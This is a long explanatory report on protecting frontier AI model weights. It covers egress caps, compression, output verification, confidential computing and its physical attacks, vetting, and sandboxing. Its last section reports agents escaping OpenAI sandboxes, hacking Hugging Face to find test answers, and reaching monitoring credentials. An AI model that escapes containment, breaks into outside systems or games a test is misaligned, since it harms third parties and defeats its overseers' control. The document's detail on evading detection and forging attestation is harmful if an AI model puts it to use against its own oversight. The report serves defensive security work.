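Brown and colleagues describe the first result as 16-fold compression, though 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. They also report that a model with 70 billion parameters kept very low numerical error at 160-fold compression, but they did not fully test whether the compressed model still worked. If it did, and if the same held for a leading model, 1 TB of weights would shrink to about 6 GB, below the 10 GB limit from the start of this section.

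For the largest models, c = 16 is a planning assumption, and nobody has published a measurement to confirm it. It could be too low, because larger models seemed easier to compress. It could also be too high, because a thief wants a leading model for difficult work, and compression may degrade performance on that work long before it lowers exam scores. Also, if the company already stores its weights at 4 bits per parameter, compressing them to 1.15 bits makes them only 3.5 times smaller.

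The study also includes a version of the formula above. It assumes an intruder who has taken over a server and hides data in answers to accounts that he controls. The model is about the size of GPT-4, at 3.6 TB. He has 200,000 accounts, can use a tenth of what they receive, and compresses the weights 32-fold. Under these assumptions, the time he needs depends enormously on what the service sends its users:

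| What the service sends | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The study assumes a 0.1% chance of detecting the attacker on any given day. On that assumption, compression raises the attacker's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.25% to 83% for the text service. The fixed daily chance is the study's weakest assumption, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because someone who moves terabytes in minutes is surely easier to spot than someone who takes six months.

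The table still shows that adding voice and video speeds up a theft far more than compression does. Brown and colleagues suggest generating pictures, sound and video on machines physically separate from those that hold the language model. The language model's machines then need to send out only text, and the company can cap their outgoing data to match.

They also tried changing the weights to make theft less rewarding. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces copied at different times wouldn't fit together, looked more promising. The researchers found a way to undo this in the single layer they tried, but rebuilding a whole model was much harder.

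Their preferred defence is a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a particular copy was in use. It takes a tenth of a second to compute and survived modest further training, though they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. The watermark doesn't slow the thief, but if the stolen model turns up, the owner can prove where it came from, find the server that leaked it and go to court. Its value therefore depends partly on having a law to enforce, and it does little against a foreign state that keeps the model to itself.

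### Making room for a tighter cap

Compression can also help the defender, because a company that shrinks its legitimate output can lower B without turning customers away. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues measured how much that output could be compressed.

The basic method works because text is predictable. Identical copies of a small language model run on both sides of the boundary and predict each next token, so the protected side sends only enough information to correct the predictions, and the user receives exactly the text that the large model wrote. On real conversations between people and chatbots, this reduced the text to 18% of its original size. Versions of the small model tuned to particular topics reduced it to 9%, or 10% when software guessed the topic from the user's request.

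The researchers reached between 3 and 4% on mathematics and programming problems by first asking the large model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible. The user then gets a different text, but it is usually just as correct.

Neither method brings the example public service's traffic under the cap. At 10%, its 1 TB a day becomes 100 GB, or about 1.2 MB per second, which is still 12 times the cap. At 3%, it is three and a half times the cap. Rinberg's post estimates how long theft would take, assuming 1 TB of weights, 1 TB of daily traffic and an intruder who takes over the whole line. It would take one day with the cap alone, ten with tuned compression and twenty with rewriting. But these figures assume the thief doesn't compress the weights. A thief who can shrink them 16-fold would need 15 hours instead of ten days.

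The most extreme method in the study works like the game of twenty questions. A weaker model outside the boundary drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. The strong model inside sends back ten bits, one per question, and the weaker model revises its draft. The ten bits take up 0.06% to 0.4% of the space of a full answer, which would bring even the public service under the cap.

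The researchers tested this with two Anthropic models, the weaker Haiku and the stronger Opus. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku couldn't, Haiku solved 23 to 72% on easier tests and 7 to 38% on harder ones after receiving ten bits from Opus. Much of the improvement came from having Haiku reconsider the problems. On a set of programming tasks, it solved 38% of such problems with Opus's answers and 36% when it answered its own questions. On competition mathematics, it did better with its own answers. Opus also had access to the correct solution during the main experiment, which it would not have in real use.

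Rinberg says the method isn't ready for production. When it fails on a question, the customer would receive a weaker answer and might never know. The researchers suggest a layered arrangement in which only the most capable model has the tightest limit and less capable models produce most of the output. This makes sense if danger rises steadily with capability, but the extra layers may bring no benefit if every model above a certain level is extremely dangerous.

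Ordinary compression also has practical drawbacks. The small model has to be outside the protected zone, so the company must be prepared to lose it, as Greenblatt noted. The copies inside and outside the zone have to make exactly the same predictions, and tiny numerical differences between chips can garble a whole message.

### Checking answers for hidden data

The remaining term in the formula is u, the share of traffic that an intruder can use unnoticed. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) is an early proposal for reducing u. Karvonen reasoned that if nobody can carry the weights out of the building, they have to leave through the internet connection, so the company should inspect the traffic on it. His filter uses a language model to flag outgoing text that seems improbable. This would catch someone who sends raw numbers, but a careful intruder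 can hide data in text that reads naturally.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a much stricter test, which checks whether the model would have written this exact answer to the same request. This is possible because the software derives the model's random choices from a starting number called a seed. With the same request and seed, the same model should produce almost the same text again.

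The scheme works in three steps:

1. The company logs every request and answer, together with the seed.
2. A separate, trusted server picks a random sample and checks each token against what the model should have produced.
3. Security staff investigate answers that differ too much.

Checking an answer takes several times less server time than generating it, because the server can process all the tokens at once. The server also needs to check only a sample of answers to catch an intruder who tampers with many of them, provided the intruder can't predict which ones it will pick.

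Some legitimate answers don't match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are. In the experiments, this left about 2% of tokens in doubt. An intruder who wants to stay hidden has to work within that margin. The researchers calculated the most data an intruder could send this way, without assuming a particular technique.

The scheme was tested on four open-weight models, with 500 requests taken from real conversations. On the largest, with 30 billion parameters, it limited the data an intruder could hide to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. A real theft would probably take even longer, because the 0.5% figure is an upper limit on what an intruder can hide.

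The 200 days assume that he can't compress the weights, however. At c = 16 the figure drops to less than two weeks.

The gain from checking also doesn't multiply with the gain from compressing outputs. Compression reduces the space each token takes up on the line, but not the number of tokens or the amount of data someone could hide in them. It mainly helps against an intruder who fills the line with stolen data, while checking helps against one who hides it in real answers, so a company facing a capable attacker would want both.

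Cost may deter some thieves. In a comment under *How would you steal model weights out of a datacenter without getting caught?*, a post about the study, a reader estimated what an intruder would pay if he had to buy the answers that carry the data. At $25 per million tokens, 1 TB would cost about $11 million even if he could fill every token with hidden data. (The reader gave $1.4 million, having counted a terabyte as a trillion bits instead of a trillion bytes.) With the checks in place, the cost rises to more than $2 billion, far above the reported cost of training GPT-4. If he compresses the weights 16-fold, it falls to about $140 million, which a state might well be willing to pay.

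The study's abstract gives a false alarm rate below 1%, while its list of contributions and the post give 0.01%. A service that sends out 1 TB of text a day produces roughly 500 billion tokens, so if the company checked them all and the 0.01% rate applied to each one, it would get about 50 million false alarms a day. Staff can't investigate single tokens, so they would have to look for patterns across users or machines. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues leave the choice of method to each company.

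The scheme also works only if the intruder hasn't compromised the checking server, the logs are tamper-evident, and he has no other way to send a signal, such as varying the timing of the answers. Someone who can take over the machines that run the model may be able to take over the checker too, so the researchers consider keeping it almost entirely disconnected. They say the scheme can't protect weights by itself. It detects hidden data but doesn't stop it from leaving unless the company holds back each answer until it passes the check.

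The same checks also reveal ordinary software faults, so a company has a commercial reason to install them even if no law requires it and no one ever tries to steal from it.

### Where the protection stops

If an egress limit is set in software, an intruder who has taken over the network can change it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore call for hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave, so that the limit holds even if nobody notices the attack. They also require companies to test regularly whether data can get out. Anthropic didn't say in its 2025 report whether hardware enforces its egress limits.

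The SL5 draft also states that the whole approach assumes the weights are much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. If they aren't, a company needs other controls. It can try to keep the assumption true by placing systems that handle a lot of data inside the enclave, or by sending out summaries instead of full results.

Limits on how much data can leave do little to protect small secrets. Many companies adapt a model to a special task with an add-on file of 10 to 200 MB. A cap of 1 GB a day would protect a terabyte of weights for almost three years, but a 100 MB add-on could leave in 2.4 hours, according to Rinberg's post. Source code and research ideas can be even smaller. The model's permitted answers are also valuable, since a rival can use them for distillation.

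Some legitimate transfers, such as backups and moving new versions of a model between sites, are larger than any sensible cap, and a thief might use any exception made for them. Sending the files on encrypted drives, as the SL5 draft requires, avoids these exceptions but leaves physical routes open. Greenblatt lists smuggling by staff and drilling through the walls among these routes. He still counts it as a major success if attackers have to use them, because the attackers then need someone on site who risks arrest. Stopping that person requires the same physical controls as an air gap.

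An intruder may also run the model on the company's own machines instead of copying it. Greenblatt considers this less bad than theft because the company can end it by shutting the intruder out, but the intruder could do serious harm before then.

Many AI companies also keep copies of their weights in other companies' data centres. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that a company's weights are no more secure than the firms that host them. A cap on data leaving the AI company's own network doesn't protect a copy on a cloud provider's network. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent security, but the examples in its 2025 report, such as audit logs and access approval, don't include a limit on outgoing data.

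Finally, the company that owns the line can always install a faster one. If its customers double, it will want to double the cap, which would halve the time a theft takes. Nobody outside the company will know about the increase unless the company publishes the cap or an inspector asks for it.

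## Hardening chips, software, suppliers and staff access

A network boundary keeps outsiders away from the model weights, but an ordinary server inside it still holds them unencrypted in memory while the model runs. The operating system, an administrator, or an intruder with a stolen administrator password can copy them. If the server belongs to a cloud provider, the provider's staff can too. Neither an air gap nor an egress limit stops any of these people from altering the model in place.

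Security engineers reduce these risks by hardening the system, which means removing unneeded software, access and trust and strengthening what remains. Much of this work is routine. RAND's list of controls for model weights includes encrypting the files, limiting who can open them, installing security updates, checking that nobody has altered the weights, and making regular backups, although each backup is another copy to protect.

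Encrypting a model's stored weights protects them only until someone runs the model. No company can run a large model on encrypted weights at a useful speed, so some machine has to decrypt them, and whoever controls that machine can normally read them.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing, which RAND expects at Security Level 4 (SL4), is meant to prevent a machine's operator from reading data while the machine processes it. The chip maker builds a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, into the processor. The hardware encrypts whatever this area stores in memory and keeps the keys from the software that runs the rest of the server.

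Suppose an AI company wants to run its model on accelerators in someone else's data centre. In the version that Thiergart and colleagues want for SL5, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The company encrypts the weights and sends them to the data centre, which can store the file but not read it.
2. The accelerator starts up. It contains a private signing key that the manufacturer built into the chip, and it loads only firmware (the chip's own control software) that carries the manufacturer's signature.
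3. The accelerator uses its key to sign a report on its hardware and software, which is the step called attestation. A server that the company trusts compares the report with a list of approved configurations.
4. If everything matches, the server releases the decryption key in a form that only that accelerator can open.
5. The accelerator shuts the host computer out of its memory, decrypts the weights and runs the model.
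6. The accelerator encrypts the answer and only then gives the host access again.

The order of the last two steps matters because the host could read the weights if the accelerator decrypted them too early. When the process works, an intruder who takes over the host finds only encrypted files.

Attestation shows which code the machine loaded, but not that the code is correct, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one chip maker's version of the technology, points out. If the approved program has a flaw that lets a customer read the weights, the report will still match the list. The company also has to trust the chip maker, which vouches for every chip with its signature.

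### The cost in speed

Companies would be reluctant to use this protection if it made their accelerators much slower. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the performance of a server with eight NVIDIA Blackwell accelerators when the protection was on and off. Running a model was about 1 to 3% slower with it on, and training was 10 to 13% slower. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in low figures, but NVIDIA's own results are not very different. In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, although the article's table shows losses of 1 to 7.5% in the amount of text produced.

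The delay comes from encrypting what passes between chips, including the commands that the host sends to the accelerator, while the calculations themselves run at full speed. Each command took about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on. In a test that imitated text generation, the host sent about 181 commands per step, and each step took 2.4 times as long. When the host sent the commands as a single package, the slowdown fell to 4%. Badly configured software can therefore lose 30 to 40% of its speed, which may explain some of the technology's reputation for being slow.

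The overhead is higher for training because the accelerators constantly exchange results and have to encrypt every exchange. If the same percentages held for a run that cost $78 million, the reported figure for GPT-4, the protection would add roughly $8 million to $10 million. The model would be worth far more than that, but Asad and Grunseid tested a single server, and frontier training uses thousands of accelerators across many servers. They also assumed the system was secure and measured only its speed.

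### What current products lack

NVIDIA's accelerators can't yet follow the six steps without an Intel or AMD host processor that has its own protected area, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. After attestation, the decryption key goes to a protected virtual machine on that processor, which passes data to the accelerator over an encrypted link. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an outside study of NVIDIA's system, notes that this virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before they reach the accelerator and can fully configure the accelerator. An attacker who breaks into the processor's protected area may therefore not need to attack the accelerator.

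Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control its own memory and check its own code, so that a compromised host can't override it. With Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the owner doesn't have to trust the host processor. Nobody knows whether suitable accelerators will be on sale in time for the 2028 or 2029 target.

Scale is another limitation, because at most eight accelerators can share one protected virtual machine. Blackwell chips encrypt the traffic between them in this arrangement, but chips from the previous generation, Hopper, do not. Eight of the Blackwell chips that Asad and Grunseid tested have about 1.5 TB of usable memory in total, which is enough for the 1 TB model in the last section's example but not for the largest models or for frontier training. Those require data to pass between servers, and the overhead of protecting that traffic is unknown.

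Outsiders also find the design hard to check because it is proprietary and very complex. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* had to reconstruct how the system works, and the security problems it found were reported to NVIDIA.

Thiergart and colleagues also object that chip makers don't promise protection against physical attacks. NVIDIA, however, excludes only "sophisticated" ones. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, including those that use devices attached to a server's memory. But they leave the encryption of the host's memory to Intel and AMD, and in late 2025 researchers showed that this encryption can be defeated with few resources.

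### Physical attacks for under $1,000

University teams published three such attacks within a few weeks of each other. WireTap (Georgia Tech and Purdue) and Battering RAM (KU Leuven and Birmingham) used equipment costing between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Both worked only on servers with an older type of memory. The third, TEE.fail, extended the method to current Intel and AMD servers.

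In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted the secret keys that Intel machines use for attestation, even from fully updated machines. They built their equipment for less than $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts, whereas earlier research had put the cost at about $170,000. With the keys, they could produce a valid attestation report for a machine that had no protection. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran AI software unprotected while the check still succeeded.

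The forged reports are more worrying than the loss of one server's data, because a thief may not have to enter the guarded data centre where a model runs. He could buy a server of an approved type, extract its key at home, and use the key to request the weights. An AI company that accepts any genuine chip might send them to him.

A company can guard against this by accepting only processors it knows are in secure buildings. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of the technology have begun to do so. However, the protection then depends on the building's locks and guards, which confidential computing was supposed to make less important.

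Neither Intel nor AMD accepted responsibility for stopping these attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fixes because physical attacks are out of scope, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes much the same position. Intel also indicated to the researchers that it can't fix existing processors with an update. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 against another physical attack that the company considered out of scope.

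*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a post on the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, objects that physical access is exactly the threat this technology is meant to address. The chip makers had said openly that they excluded physical access, but the objection still seems right about how customers use the products. In a typical cloud, the company that owns the machines also runs the software on them. The AMD primer explains that a customer is supposed to distrust this company as the operator of the software while trusting it not to tamper with the hardware. That makes sense if the danger is a hacked administrator account or a curious employee working remotely, but much less sense if it is the company itself or a government that can give it orders.

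These attacks are harder than the price of the equipment suggests. An amateur in RAND's lowest class could afford it, but would also need time with a running machine and control of its operating system. The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. However, Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes a 2026 attack that defeated AMD's protection, including attestation, through software alone, without physical access.

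### The Weight Custody Manifest

The physical attacks matter most when the AI company distrusts the machine's owner. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard for that situation called the Weight Custody Manifest. It lets a model's developer decide where the model's weights can be decrypted after they leave the developer's own servers.

Some customers insist on running leading models on infrastructure they control, such as a data centre in their own country (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The developer can put conditions in a contract but has no technical way to enforce them. A standard that locks model weights to approved hardware could help with this. It could also allow exceptions to an export ban or an isolated network when a government approves a transfer to an ally. The ally would receive an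 encrypted copy that only approved machines could open.

The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a prototype for leasing a model to an untrusted borrower, with a usage meter and an off switch that the borrower couldn't remove. The prototype was slow because it ran on ordinary Intel processors instead of accelerators, and its makers acknowledged that they still had to deal with some hardware attacks.

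Under the new standard, the customer's machine requests a single-use number from a key server and must include it in its attestation report, so nobody can reuse an old report. The key server checks the signatures, confirms that nobody has revoked them, and compares the running software with what the developer approved. If everything matches, the server encrypts the decryption key for that one program on that one machine; otherwise, the machine gets no key. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

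OPAQUE reports that it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100, a Hopper accelerator, and on protected AMD and Intel servers at two cloud providers. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the key server and the customer's machine inside one ordinary program, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder instead of a real key. All 91 checks in the accompanying test suite pass, but they skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. The demonstration can show a developer that the rules work as written, but the developer would have to test the actual machines to find out whether they keep the weights secret.

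Even a successful test on real machines wouldn't solve the harder problem that the customer owns the hardware. He can keep it undisturbed in a building for years, and chip makers don't claim to protect against the attacks this makes possible. If he extracts a machine's signing key, the key server can't distinguish his forged reports from genuine ones. OPAQUE acknowledges this limit. Withdrawing his access doesn't help once he has a readable copy.

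The standard therefore suits customers who are honest but might be careless or get hacked, which could include an allied government with a reputation to protect. The developer still needs a contract, and a court that can enforce it, against a customer determined to steal the model.

### Controlling which code runs

Even with perfect memory encryption, a chip would leak the weights if it ran a program that copied them into its output. The enclave guards against this by running only signed code, and Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator itself to enforce this rule, even when an attacker fully controls the host. The firmware matters most because it operates the other protections, so anyone who can replace it can turn off attestation and memory isolation.

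Checking programs one at a time does not control the order in which they run. An accelerator runs a model as a long series of small operations, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers or moving a result from one part of memory to another. Even if every operation is harmless on its own and properly signed, an attacker who chooses their order might combine them to move the weights into the output. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and report that current accelerators have no defence against it.

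One possible defence is firmware that checks whether the operations run in an approved order. Another is to merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these can't leak data, alone or together. A company can use the second method without the chip maker's help, but its software becomes harder to write. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether either method is practical for the full range of work in an enclave. Interpretability research is probably the hardest case because it depends on improvised code.

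Signed code also moves some of the risk to the people who sign it. A thief who can get a malicious program through testing, or who controls the signing key, no longer needs to defeat the chip's protections.

### Tampering and suppliers

Data must be unencrypted while an accelerator computes with it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want tamper protection around the accelerator's computing cores and memory, as well as the small component that stores the keys. The chip would detect an attempt to open or probe it and might erase its secrets in response.

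An attacker with access to the factory could alter a chip before the company buys it, adding a hidden way past every other protection. The draft requires buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery, to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that the attestation reports are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Buyers must also inspect critical hardware with X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests, before first use and periodically afterwards.

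Sampling is a weak defence against an adversary who alters only a few chips. Suppose a company buys 100,000 accelerators and inspects 1,000 of them. If an adversary has altered ten, the chance that the sample includes any of them is slightly under 10%, and the inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration. Ten altered chips might be enough to steal a model's weights, because a single server with access to the weights can hold a complete copy.

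The company therefore has to know where its hardware comes from. Thiergart and colleagues ask it to keep an inventory of suppliers, assess them continuously, and write its security requirements into contracts that also bind subcontractors. They recommend using several suppliers for critical parts, so that an adversary can't reach everything through one of them, but accept that the market won't always allow this. Some of the better options need government cooperation. For example, private companies can use the American government's Trusted Foundry programme for secure chip manufacturing only if they are working on a government contract.

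### Two people for every sensitive act

People still have to install the machines, approve the code and hold the keys. Like RAND's SL3, the SL5 draft requires a second person's approval for sensitive operations, especially those involving protected weights and their cryptographic keys. A company can enforce the rule by splitting a key between two employees, so neither half works alone. The rule is less effective if the two employees conspire, and NIST's catalogue suggests rotating the duty among staff to make that harder.

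The draft also sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights.

| Sensitivity level | Screening and monitoring | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Background disclosure form, periodic criminal checks and account audits | Standard confidentiality agreement and acceptance of monitoring |
| 3 | The same form, with closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
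| 4 | Interviews with the employee and with references | Notice of travel; two-person approval |
| 5, custodians of the weights | The same interviews and the most intensive monitoring | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. At least one of the two people who approve an operation on the weights must be at level 5.

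The access rules would be difficult for a research company. Only staff with level 5 clearance, the highest, may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Every office on the SL5 network is in a Red Zone, so the San Francisco researcher in the earlier example would need level 5 clearance or a constant escort, even though she never opens the weight file. A company with hundreds of researchers would have to employ many escorts or give most of its researchers level 5 clearance, which would weaken the idea of a small group of custodians.

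Thiergart and colleagues consider this the strongest vetting a private company can feasibly do, but doubt it is enough against a leading state. The disclosure form is modeled on the one the American government uses for security clearances. But a government can check the answers against its own records and intelligence, while a company can use only sources legally open to private firms. A foreign intelligence service with years to prepare could probably find or create a recruit whose history looks clean in those sources.

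Employment and privacy law also limits what the company can do. The draft lists monitoring in California and Illinois as an unresolved problem, and many leading AI companies are headquartered in California. The draft also has no settled standard for screening people who aren't American citizens or who work in foreign offices.

The first open question in the draft is therefore whether companies need the government's help with vetting. Thiergart and colleagues suggest classified contracts, sharing of government information, or new statutory powers. A company can't reach the intended level of security in this area just by spending more on technology, and it may need the law to change first.

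### OpenAI's six measures

Many of these ideas were already in OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), a post from May of that year. OpenAI proposed six measures:

- trusted computing for accelerators, so that weights stay encrypted until they reach an authorised chip
- isolation of sensitive networks from the internet, and of each cloud customer from the others and from the provider
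- stronger physical security for data centres, perhaps including remote "kill switches" that cut off a site or wipe its data
- audits and compliance programmes specific to AI
- the use of AI to defend computer systems
- redundant protections, and research into how to get around them

In the post, which was a call for investment, OpenAI described confidential computing for GPUs as "still nascent", expected flaws like those in earlier processors, and considered the technology's success "far from given". It also thought "airgap" was too vague a term for systems that people have to manage and use, and preferred flexible isolation that would let the most sensitive work run offline.

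OpenAI already had some simpler protections for unreleased weights. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, which covers an OpenAI post from the following month, lists approval by several people, private network links and restrictions on outgoing traffic among them.

Progress on the six measures since then has been uneven. Trusted computing has become a standard product, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support for it on three generations of accelerators. OpenAI's own work on it seems unfinished. Its recent job advertisement, *Hardware Platform Security Architect*, seeks someone to align hardware with the company's trusted-computing requirements. Researchers, mostly at universities, have studied ways around the protections, as OpenAI wanted, and the attacks of late 2025 support the company's warning about flaws.

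The SL5 draft is the most developed attempt at a security standard specific to AI, and its acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security. It doesn't yet provide the independent audit described in the 2024 post, because companies would certify their own buildings.

Isolation took longer, and OpenAI's offline training environments came more than two years after the proposal. By then the reason for isolation had shifted from stopping human attackers from stealing a model to containing models that attack other systems, a threat that none of the six measures in the 2024 post addressed. In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI began to require stronger sandboxes for any work that runs code written by a model, SecurityWeek reported.

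## Isolating a model that may attack its own boundary

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which code or an AI agent runs with restricted access to everything else. Most of the defences described so far assume an outside intruder who wants the weights, but a sandbox has to contain a model that already runs on the company's own accelerators with tools the company gave it.

An egress limit slows a model that tries to copy its own weights to an outside machine. It does little against a model that breaks into another company's servers, because that model mostly has to send commands, which take up a few kilobytes and fit under any practical cap.

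| Measure | Against an intruder who wants the weights | Against a model trying to get out |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Blocks remote access | Blocks remote access to the outside world, but not to other machines on the same network |
| Egress limit | Slows the copying of weights | Slows a model that copies its own weights, but does little against short commands |
| Approved code only | Stops him from running a copying program in the enclave | Stops the model from running programs it has written there |
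| Two-person approval | Forces him to recruit or deceive a second employee | Forces the model to deceive two people |
| Confidential computing | Hides the weights from the machine's operator | Does little |
| Staff screening | Makes it harder to plant a spy | Does little |

Confidential computing may even get in the way, because staff who supervise a hostile model need to see what it is doing.

The SL5 draft mainly defends against theft. Its chapter *Threat model* mentions that a hostile model might sabotage research or copy itself out, but Thiergart and colleagues included no measures specific to such models. Any protection is a by-product of the rules against spies. In the earlier example, the model in Texas wrote code that ran outside its enclave. A hostile model could use that code to look for weaknesses in the wider network. The air gap would still separate the model from the outside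 world, but the company's research software and many of its other machines are on the model's side of the gap.

### What OpenAI's sandboxes were for

The best evidence on how well sandboxes contain models comes from the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring hacking ability with ExploitGym, 898 tasks in which a model has to write a working attack on flawed software. The model mostly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, played a smaller part. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to see the models' full ability, and was relying on isolation instead.

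OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the intended isolation. Each test ran in its own container, a packaged environment that looks like a separate computer to the software inside it. The agent could use a command line, programming tools and sometimes a browser. Separate network rules controlled what the container could reach. Some tasks allowed no internet access, while others allowed limited browsing through a central store of web content. Agents got software packages from an internal server instead of public websites. OpenAI also intended most agents to have no contact with each other.

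The agents got out by misusing a shared service that the sandbox allowed them to reach and that had its own internet connection.

Once out, the agents looked for answers to the test and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. They ran code on its production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Some also copied private test data into a public dataset, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Alspach counts four outside services that the agents compromised, including Hugging Face.

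Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the attackers altered its public models or datasets. The company still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in forensic specialists and notify the police.

When the agents broke into OpenAI's own research network, they gained full control of a cluster that supported its sandboxes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the secrets they read there included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A model that escapes its sandbox may therefore be able to reach the tools meant to detect it.

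### Fifty-five days to make the connection

OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, during training. The company connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July.

| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Gained unintended internet access | A team noticed around this time, but the incident leaders did not grasp the significance |
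| 27 June | Scanned the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | Opened a security incident, took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Regained internet access on 8 July | Had resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the intrusion |
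| 16–17 July | | Learned of the attack from Hugging Face's disclosure and contacted it as a customer |
| 19–20 July | Took over a research cluster | Followed up an alert and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Better sensors alone would not have prevented the delay. The alert on 27 June worked, and staff traced it to the right test, but they let the test run. On 5 July the responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the shared service. They treated this mainly as a flaw in the service, so they blocked the known route, removed the exposed credentials and restarted the tests. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and the agents were back on the internet less than two days later. OpenAI had blocked one route but had not changed the model's ability to find another or its reasons for looking.

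Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems first, but didn't know whose model was behind it. It tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. It then used an open-weight model on its own machines to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents by comparing evidence. OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. One of OpenAI's server names also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

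Much of this timeline depends on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI commissioned an analysis from two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page report therefore doesn't assess how OpenAI handled the warnings in May and June, or why it took another week to find the link. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

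Axios reports that two other companies, Anthropic and Meta, said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

### The repairs

OpenAI began to contain the damage on 20 July and published a longer plan in August. The repairs address different weaknesses, and some were unfinished when the plan came out.

The first was to deny all outbound traffic from the research sandboxes. OpenAI's longer-term rule allows connections only to a short list of approved destinations, so a connection stays closed if an engineer forgets to write a rule for it. High-risk work is not allowed to reach the internet, even through another system, and can use only stored web content. This addresses the indirect route out, but someone still has to find every such route, and the original mistake was overlooking one.

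OpenAI also removed the shared service from the sandbox environment, which is the most direct fix. The company is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that sandboxes can reach. A model might find an unknown flaw in any service that remains.

Stronger sandboxes address a different weakness. Containers on the same machine share its kernel, the central part of the operating system. The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack* explains that a successful attack on the kernel can expose the whole machine. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents got from a container to the host machine. OpenAI now requires small virtual machines, each with its own kernel, and the processor's hardware helps keep them separate from the host. A model that defeats the kernel in its sandbox would need another flaw to reach the host. This is an improvement, but the software that runs the virtual machines can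 have flaws too.

High-risk work also gets two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. OpenAI wants the second to hold if a model breaks the first. It is also adding controls that stop a compromised system from changing its own network boundary, because in July the agents used stolen credentials to open new connections between internal systems and the internet. The two layers are not independent if one account can administer both, because a model that steals that account's password can get through both.

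Locking down a model's weights stops anyone from starting it again, but to turn the model off quickly, a company also has to know where every copy is running. By 23 July OpenAI had reported shutting down all work with that family of research models. It moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. It then found one more version, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July, nine days after the first containment measures.

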